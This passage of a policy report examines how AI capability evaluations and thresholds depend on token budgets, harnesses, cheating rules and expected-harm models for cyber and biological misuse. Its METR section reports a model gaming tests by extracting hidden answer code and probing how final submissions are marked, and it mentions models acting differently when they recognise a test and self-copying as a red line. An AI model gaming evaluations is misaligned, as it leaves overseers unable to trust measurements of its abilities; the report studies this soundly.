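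The completion counts therefore don't show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better at this range than the older one, or that either is better than GPT-5.5. This uncertainty also weakens the comparison between the two companies' April models, whose official ratings seemed to conflict with their scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks.

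The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full completions because it includes partial progress. But the steps are not equally hard, and a model that finishes 31 of them has still not taken over the network.

### How far the token budget moves the score

UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the range. No model it tested could finish with a budget below 30 million, according to its *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that none of the models could carry out the attack.

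The budget matters for shorter tasks too. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in its tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings is 5.4 points per doubling, so the same model would succeed about 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens. If a rule required safeguards at a 20% success rate, an evaluator using 10 million tokens would clear the model and one using 50 million would not.

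Larger token budgets also lengthen a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. UK AISI uses a probability of 80% for its cyber tasks. At that level, the time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

UK AISI has kept the 2.5 million token limit for its long-running series so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. The limit also understates the rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the institute found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit.

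A criminal has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, since even at UK AISI's limit of 50 million, an attempt at one of its shorter tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for testing security agents at a fixed cost instead of at their peak performance, because organisations that use them for defence have to work within a budget. That is sensible for a company choosing a product, but a reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs results at several budgets, including large ones. Extra computing does not help on every task. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, as it can with code.

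Evaluators don't always measure a model's budget in the same unit. UK AISI and Irregular, another evaluator, both tested whether larger budgets improved models' results on cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and each used its own private tasks. Both found that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. Their agreement makes the general finding more convincing, but nobody could use one organisation's scores to check the other's. Both also ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

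### When the model cheats

METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one.

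METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range of the tests |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. UK AISI estimates that time horizons on METR's software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take about 19 months, so a reader could mistake a change in the marking rule for that much progress.

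The 11.3-hour figure reflects what the model achieved within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the work properly. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it lost all its data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting estimate of 71 hours has an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which is too wide to be much use. The figure of over 270 hours includes successful cheating as success, so it exaggerates the model's programming skill, but a reviewer worried about models that evade restrictions would want to know how often the cheating worked.

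METR (2026) considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence for it came from the model's developer.

A second evaluator could have used METR's usual rule and still gotten a different figure, because METR believes that the wording of tasks and the harness instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The second evaluator would also have needed similar access. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model described as "railfree" and let it read the model's private reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns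 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores better if it needs fewer moves.

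The difference lies mainly in what the model can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also lists the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

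| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second, a gap nearly as striking. Even with no reasoning, it scored far higher with the second harness than it did with the first at any effort setting.

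Both scores are valid. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it is better for comparing developers. The other harness shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. People who use or misuse a model will generally have such features, so the higher score is probably more relevant to danger. Jackson and colleagues likewise prefer to assess the risk of a whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than that of the model alone.

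OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra suggest that the effect is real.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can distort the gap between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself repeated. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score on that harness was about eight times Sol's, but the mixed comparison made it look almost thirteen times as high.

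### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have tested models together to find out how such choices affect results. Their institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

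In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's second joint exercise, which examined whether the language of a test changes the result. According to NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the institutes tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. This matters for any international threshold because a safeguard that works in English may not protect people who write in Swahili or Korean.

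The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from testing conversation to testing agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (NAAIMES, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

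UK AISI reports that agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English, slightly more than in other languages overall. But in some cases language made no noticeable difference, and in others agents did worse in English. An evaluator therefore can't predict the result in another language by subtracting a fixed number of points from the English result. Results also differed between the two models tested, with Model A passing at most about 57% of the tests in any language and Model B at most about 35%.

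Agents did much worse than chatbots had. The best pass rates for individual combinations of model and risk were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the network had limited data, so UK AISI treats the gap only as a possible sign that agents are harder to make safe. The gap could still matter for a review, because an agent with access to an email account might send a fraudulent email in the middle of a longer job, while a chatbot may refuse to write one.

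The third exercise also examined AI models as judges of other models' answers. These judges save a lot of human time, but two evaluators who use different judges may give the same answer different marks. NAAIMES now recommends that evaluators compare a sample of an AI judge's marks with human marks and consider using several judges.

This advice is part of the network's first best-practice guidance, which it completed in July 2026 after members reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego the previous December. The guidance separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always mark by the same criteria, but they may sometimes use different instructions and settings for different models, because an instruction that suits one model can make another look incapable.

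Evaluators who adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model could end up tailoring them to the test questions. The guidance therefore suggests that they adjust the instructions using one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, they might use 70% to 80% of the questions for this adjustment and keep the rest for the final test. They should also record the exact model version and settings, run each question several times and report the uncertainty.

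These rules would prevent many avoidable disagreements, but they cover only automated question-and-answer tests. The network left out agents, studies of uplift to human users, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Those areas matter most for capability thresholds, and The Last Ones is itself a test of agents. UK AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network's members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

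### When models pass everything

A test becomes saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. For example, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter harness, so the test could no longer show how much the extra reasoning helped.

UK AISI has a similar problem with its shorter cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that every current leading model has solved all the basic ones since at least February 2026. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the limit, and the other one every time without it. Once a model solves every task, evaluators know that its horizon is long but can't say how long. Without the token limit, UK AISI can't calculate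 the horizons.

If governments had agreed that a horizon of 40 hours on cyber tasks should trigger the strictest safeguards, UK AISI could not tell from its current tasks whether the best models had reached it. Their horizons could be just past 12 hours or well past 40.

Harder tests would help, but different evaluators' results may be less comparable. UK AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It notes that such tests cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill. Two evaluators who hire different defenders could then get different results from the same model on the same network. Software defenders would be easier to copy, but might challenge attackers less than people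 would.

### What a common protocol would fix

Evaluators could remove the differences that come from unstated choices by agreeing on a protocol. It could specify the model version, harness, budget, number of attempts and treatment of cheating, and require anyone who reports a score to report these too. Readers could then see that Astra's score of 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% came from different tests.

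A protocol could also require more attempts. At UK AISI's average of $10 per attempt, sixty attempts at one of its shorter tasks would cost about $600, which is trivial for a government institute or a large developer. Repeating this for many tasks, models and budgets would cost much more, and some smaller evaluators could not afford it. They could at least publish the uncertainty in their results, so that readers would not treat 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 as a proven difference.

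Evaluators would also need a way to check that they were following the protocol correctly. They have no equivalent of a dosimeter laboratory's reference source, because no AI model has a known true ability. NAAIMES suggests that evaluators compare early results with published scores, including the developer's, and investigate large differences. This can reveal a faulty set-up, but if the only published score comes from the developer, an error or exaggeration in it could influence the outside check. It would be better for several institutes to test the same version of a model separately and compare their results before any of them sees the developer's.

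Secrecy is harder to solve. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't easily check. But a published test soon loses its value if developers train new models on it, and some test material is dangerous. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold dangerous material and details that would spoil the test. A second evaluator would then need confidential access to what was withheld to repeat the work, and someone would have to decide who gets that access.

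A protocol also would not stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators could all agree that a model completes The Last Ones six times in ten and still not know how many more companies would suffer serious attacks if criminals could use the model.

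## Converting different AI thresholds into one measure of expected harm

Developers set thresholds to prevent harm to people, but a test score only describes a model. Several researchers have proposed linking test scores to harm by estimating how much harm a model would add in an average year. With good estimates, a reviewer could compare OpenAI's cyber threshold, Google DeepMind's threshold and a legal definition of catastrophe on one scale. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the harm caused by each success. For AI, most of these numbers come from judgement and very few from records of past accidents.

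### Choosing an acceptable risk first

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold for AI might be that releasing a model must not raise the annual chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 1 in 1,000.

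Risk thresholds let a company compare unlike dangers in the same unit. A developer might spend heavily to prevent two expected deaths a year from one hazard while ignoring another that would cause twenty. Estimating deaths per year for both hazards would reveal this imbalance, which capability thresholds could hide. The unit should also be absolute. As Koessler and colleagues point out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks, so relative uplift is not very informative until it is multiplied by the size of the original problem.

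A company that fixes the acceptable risk before testing a model is less able to decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. But it also knows what figure its estimate has to stay under, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the company could adjust it to fit. One suggested remedy is to have different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total.

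They recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed it, and then test for that capability. If the risk estimate later suggested that the capability threshold was too lax, the company could still keep the threshold, provided it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

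Converting thresholds into one measure of expected harm doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite industries and countries whose tolerated frequency for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose a level for AI.

### Six steps from a benchmark to a sum of money

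Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to produce the estimate:

1. Choose scenarios by attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, their categories give 560 combinations, so they pick a representative few.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage from a success.
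3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI.
4. Choose evidence about what AI models can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), includes a worked ransomware example, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment:

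10 groups × 200 attacks each × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Some of this can be checked. At an average ransom of $165,000, each group would collect about $2.1 million a year. With ten members, that is $210,000 each, or perhaps $150,000 after costs, which is a believable income for a skilled criminal. A result of $20 million each, or $500, would have been a reason to recheck the inputs.

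The fifth step is much harder to check. An expert considers a hypothetical model that can reliably solve one benchmark task and nothing harder, and estimates how likely a criminal gang would be to write a certain kind of malware with it. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who know both AI and cybercrime. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried language models as substitute experts. The models' estimates closely followed the trend of one of two human groups.

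In the last step, a computer draws a value for each input from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results support claims such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

### Estimating without accident data

Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was to check, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it only shows that an expert can spot a number that would look wrong to other experts too. If all the experts had shared a mistaken belief, he would have had no reason to object to a number based on it.

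The method probably also understates risk when a few events cause most of the damage, because its ranges reflect uncertainty about the average but not how much individual events vary. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. An expert who has seen only ordinary attacks might estimate the average at $1 million.

The method also does not measure how the inputs affect one another. If AI doubles a crime's chance of success, the crime becomes more profitable and more people may attempt it. If the number of attempts also doubled, the harm would quadruple.

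Better data could correct some of these errors. Murray and colleagues considered reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust analysis in 2025, whereas *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes incident records that show recurring real-world harm. Investigators can test a forecast of ten times more damage from fraud by looking for the increase. But they cannot determine from fraud records, however many there are, how likely an AI system is to help shut down a national electricity grid.

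### Attempts, success and harm

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used this approach to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a common scale. For each type of attack, they calculate:

Expected annual harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success, measured in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological attacks.

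Crime existed before AI, so they subtract the harm that would have happened anyway:

Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half of them succeed, and each successful attack causes $4 million in harm, for a total of $100 billion a year. The estimate then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed. The added harm is 3,000 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

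The same calculation for every type of attack gives the following totals, if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers:

| Type of attack | Added attempts | Chance that an added attempt succeeds | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
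| Ransomware against smaller companies | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion, large companies | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Four most advanced types, including attacks on infrastructure | 2% to 5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | $67.9 billion |

The way a developer releases a model changes how many attackers can use it, so the total is then multiplied by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers. It is 2 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. For a service open only to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate buyers.

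### How firm is $67.9 billion?

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with this figure, so it could be from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion even with the other inputs fixed. The estimate includes what companies spend on defence as well as what criminals take, but leaves out stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, although many victims never report.

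Anterola and colleagues say they chose the attack numbers, success rates and losses in each row so that the rows would add up to $500 billion, and that the added attempts and exposure factors are their own assumptions. They warn against using the results to decide on a release.

The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts at The Last Ones, the practice network with no active defenders. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the estimated chances of success at each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%. They say they have not resolved this sevenfold difference. With the lower figure, the total would fall to about $52 billion.

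The table counts only the added attempts, so it leaves out any help the model gives existing criminals, which is a bigger omission. If their success rates rose to match those of the newcomers in the first six rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI, which would lower the total. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. Anterola and colleagues expect defensive AI to be most mature against phishing, common malware and similar crimes, which account for 73% of the total. If defenders prevented half of the added harm from these crimes, the total would be $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, the total would be $18.25 billion.

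A weaker model that never completed the practice network would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, because most of the harm comes from ordinary fraud, and the estimate for fraud doesn't depend on the model's score on the range. The dollar calculation therefore doesn't explain why safeguards should begin at a first completion. On these assumptions, they should have begun much earlier.

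### Cutting exposure to 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues ask how far a developer would have to restrict a model to keep its added harm below $1 billion a year:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

Effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access, or to 7.4% using the low estimate of cybercrime and 0.74% using the high one.

They break exposure into the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often they escape detection. These are multiplied together, and leakage, such as a stolen copy of the model, is added on. Imagine that 10% of attackers get an account, safeguards leave them 80% of the model's ability, rate limits halve their speed, and monitoring misses 30% of them. With leakage of 0.2%:

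0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.002 = 1.4%

The developer would barely meet the target. If leakage were really 0.5%, exposure would be 1.7% and the developer would miss it. Few companies, if any, could measure their own leakage that precisely.

For vetted customers only, the central estimate of expected harm is $0.32 billion a year, which is below the target. This result depends entirely on assumed exposure factors, and the figure doubles with the high estimate of cybercrime.

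The $1 billion target is California's figure for a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is an annual total across millions of incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference.

In the estimate's own inputs, only two of the ten types of attack, both at the most advanced level, have an average loss above $1 billion. Together they contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, and the model would add roughly one such incident every 380 years. On these assumptions, the incidents that California's law describes are rare and account for almost none of the total, even though the total is about 68 times the law's $1 billion threshold.

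### A cyber floor of one success

Anterola and colleagues also propose common minimum thresholds, or floors. The lowest cyber floor applies when a model completes The Last Ones at a rate "distinguishable from zero", with 100 million tokens per attempt, a fixed harness and a preset number of attempts. Higher floors would cover finding unknown flaws in real software and breaking into well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues justify the lowest floor by the change from models that never completed The Last Ones to models that sometimes do, and it doesn't depend on the dollar estimates.

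To guard against one lucky attempt triggering the floor, evaluators calculate a confidence interval for the true success rate using the Clopper–Pearson method. The floor applies only if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

This safeguard does almost nothing. For one success in n attempts, the lower end of a 95% interval is:

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With one success in 10 attempts, the lower end of the interval is 0.25%. With one success in 1,000 attempts, it is 0.0025%, which is still above zero. A single success always passes the test, as it should, because a model that has done something once has a success rate above zero. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero, so the model fails. The rule therefore only requires at least one completion, and calculating the interval never changes the result.

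The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the floor in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Choosing the number beforehand prevents a developer from stopping early because the model hasn't yet succeeded, but a common floor also requires all developers to use the same number.

Evaluators could make the safeguard work by requiring the lower end to exceed a larger value, such as 5%. A model would need three completions in ten attempts to meet that requirement. GPT-5.5 would have fallen short with its first reported result of two out of ten, but passed with the later figure of three. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a value because somebody would have to defend it. That is a fair reason to prefer a simple rule, but under the simple rule a lucky attempt is still a trigger.

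Treating one completion as a trigger is defensible if the response is modest, such as more testing and closer monitoring. Someone should first check that the model didn't exploit a mistake in the test, because a confidence interval can't rule that out. The floor is less useful for comparing the leading models, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have both passed it.

### No floor for biological weapons

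Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each. They had hoped to set a minimum for the resulting probability. They found that developers already described the lower level of danger in fairly similar terms, but that nobody had the evidence to estimate the chance of completing each stage.

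Cybercrime happens every day, so investigators can check an estimate against actual incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for the full sequence, and h is a guess about an event that hasn't happened. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets an upper bound on their rate. If there had been none in 30 years, a true rate much above 1 in 10 per year would be implausible. But annual rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would both fit the record, and a regulator might treat them very differently.

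Model tests don't fill the gap, because AI models already do very well on questions about planning, and written tests hardly measure the physical work and practical skill that the later stages involve. Anthropic has run trials in which experts work with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had named in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall might be due to chance.

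Physical barriers offer some reassurance, but less than it may seem. If AI raises the chance of successful planning from 20% to 80%, and the remaining stages together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the overall chance rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12,500. That is still small, but it is a fourfold increase, and it would be fourfold however hard the later stages were. The barriers may also weaken as laboratories automate more of their work, and an estimate based on one route past a stage will be too low for an attacker who has several.

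Anterola and colleagues specify a future floor but don't give it a number. It would apply when experts' estimates, combined by simulation, showed enough uplift at the stages that now hold attackers back. Leaving out the number seems right, because people would probably trust a made-up floor too much, and companies might treat everything below it as safe.

### Five times the usual speed for three months

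Automated AI research has no single victim or type of attack, so N × P × h does not apply. Anterola and colleagues use the speed of progress instead. Their floor applies when a model causes AI to advance at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months.

The figures reconcile Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's threshold of doubled speed yields 12 extra months of progress over a year. OpenAI's threshold of fivefold speed yields the same gain in three months, if that is what its "several months" means. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either threshold. The floor uses the higher speed because the floor should be a trigger that every company already accepts.

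The speed measure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compares a developer's newest model with one released at least three months earlier, then divides the yearly gain by the developer's past trend. That trend has to come from a fixed period, because if it were updated every year, steady acceleration would raise it too, and progress might never look unusual.

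Their example is Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, 134 days earlier:

- Recent speed: 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
- Earlier trend: 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- Ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7.

Anthropic's progress was well above its old trend but did not reach the floor. The scores are slightly imprecise, and Anthropic calculated them with its own selection of benchmarks. Still, a one-point error in each gain would put the ratio somewhere from about 2.4 to 3.0.

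A crossing might not be detected in time. By the earliest date on which the floor could apply, the developer would already have made 15 months' worth of progress in three months. If outsiders then waited two months for the model's release, the developer could make another ten months' worth at the same speed. The gain also happened before the new model existed, so the model that triggers the floor has yet to contribute to research. Anterola and colleagues accept that the measure captures only past progress, and suggest that outside audits may be necessary if companies delay releases to avoid it.

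A company whose progress accelerated slightly less would never cross the floor. If it ran at four times its old speed for a whole year, it would make four years' worth of progress without crossing it, although it would have passed Anthropic's doubling months earlier. The two policies match only over exactly three months. Anthropic's wording also covers expected progress, so Anthropic can act on a forecast, whereas the floor can be applied only to actual scores.

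The floor is therefore better at confirming that a dramatic acceleration has happened than at warning of one. A useful warning would have to trigger at a lower speed, perhaps twice the trend, and would need regular tests of models that the company uses internally. It would also produce more false alarms, some of which might come from an ordinary increase in computing power. But Anterola and colleagues argue that very fast progress may call for extra precautions whatever its cause, because it makes other dangers arrive sooner.

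### Red lines

Some people would forbid certain outcomes outright instead of estimating their expected harm. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea of a red line to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable rather than as risks to manage. Countries banned landmines without first having to calculate their expected harm.

A red line for AI might forbid any system from copying itself onto outside computers without permission. It would apply to every developer, regardless of the model's benefits or what competitors do, so a developer could not justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little risk when others already exist. A red line can also protect people who never agreed to bear a risk, which a calculation of average harm may not do.

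But a ban still requires somebody to recognise a violation. An inspector can identify a landmine by looking at it, whereas a violation of a red line that forbids a catastrophe becomes clear only when it is too late. If the red line instead forbids the ability to cause a catastrophe, evaluators need a test for that ability, and they will again disagree about harnesses, budgets and the number of attempts.

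No developer can prove that a system will never copy itself. If a system did not copy itself in any of 300 tests, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it does so in fewer than about 1% of similar situations. A government that wanted more assurance would have to say how much, which means setting an acceptable probability, though perhaps a very low one.

Red lines work best for conduct that people can observe before the harm occurs. For example, an inspector could check contracts and system designs for compliance with the rule "No developer may give a model control of nuclear weapons". The rule "No model may pose an unacceptable biological risk" is harder to check because its meaning depends on who defines "unacceptable".

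### Comparing developers and deciding about a model

Expected harm is most useful for comparing ways to release the same model. The uncertain figure for global cybercrime affects every option equally, so a reviewer can ask whether vetting customers cuts exposure by half or by 99% without knowing whether that figure is $100 billion or $1 trillion.

Expected harm is a much less informative measure of the difference between models. In the results that Anterola and colleagues use, Mythos Preview completed the practice network three times as often as GPT-5.5, yet its estimated harm under public access is only 21% higher ($67.9 billion against $55.9 billion). Most of each total comes from the same assumptions about fraud. To compare models, it makes more sense to look at results from a shared test, with their uncertainty, than to convert them into dollars.

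Anterola and colleagues are confident that harm under public access exceeds $1 billion a year, because it does so even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime. But this check varies only one input. With the lowest estimate, the total would fall below $1 billion if AI added about 1.5% to phishing attempts instead of 20%, with similar cuts elsewhere. Such a small increase may be unlikely, but no cited measurement rules it out. A range for every input would show how much the conclusion depends on each one.

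The floors and red lines work better as triggers, because people can agree in advance what follows when a developer crosses one. Extra tests could follow if a model completes a practice network once, and a ban could follow if a developer gives a model control of a weapon. Neither rule requires a forecast of criminal behaviour. However, triggers need a clear event, and for biological misuse the only one at present is an attack.

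A government could also use expected harm to decide whether to allow a release, but it would first have to choose an acceptable annual figure, which a law about single incidents doesn't supply. Until the government chooses one, the calculation is probably most useful for deciding what evidence to request. Because the result depends on exposure, a reviewer can ask a developer how many banned customers opened new accounts last year, how much misuse its monitoring missed in trials, and who could have copied the model.

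## Reviewing a developer's safety process without agreed hazard limits

Reviewers can ask a developer how many banned customers came back, or who could have copied its model, without first agreeing on how much harm is acceptable. Regulators of food and chemicals also wanted to reduce harm that they could not easily measure, so they required companies to plan for it. Their experience suggests that reviewers of AI developers could find many serious failures this way, but that a safety plan can easily become a document nobody uses.

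### When regulators require a plan

A government can tell a factory which equipment to install, or set an outcome standard and let the factory choose how to meet it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) examine another approach, in which the government sets process standards that require each company to study its own hazards, choose controls, keep records and correct what goes wrong. They call this management-based regulation.

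Equipment rules work best when companies are alike and their technology changes slowly. Outcome standards need a result that the government can measure cheaply, such as the smoke from a chimney. Management-based regulation makes most sense where neither condition holds, as in food processing. Inspectors can't see bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the food has left the plant, and juice makers use different ingredients and methods. AI developers also differ from one another and change their methods quickly, and nobody can cheaply measure how much a model adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

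In the late 1990s, American regulators began requiring food companies to follow a planning method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A company that sells cooked chicken, for example, lists what could go wrong at each stage and identifies undercooking as a hazard, so the oven becomes a control point. The company sets a minimum temperature, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do with a batch that falls short. Inspectors can then examine the plan, the temperature records and the oven.

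The food company chooses its own minimum temperature, much as an AI developer chooses its own capability thresholds. But the food company has to justify its choice, and regulators check more than its plan. In meat and poultry plants, the US Department of Agriculture also tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against set standards.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

A requirement to act on a plan can discourage a company from planning. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a calculation. Suppose a study of a factory has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it voluntarily if it costs less than that.

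Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a safety measure that would cost the company $2 million, and that the regulator would insist on it. The average value of the study becomes:

0.10 × $1 million − 0.10 × $2 million = −$100,000

The company is now better off not doing the study, even if it is free. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator who wants companies to act on their plans usually has to require the planning too, and must be able to see the data behind the plans.

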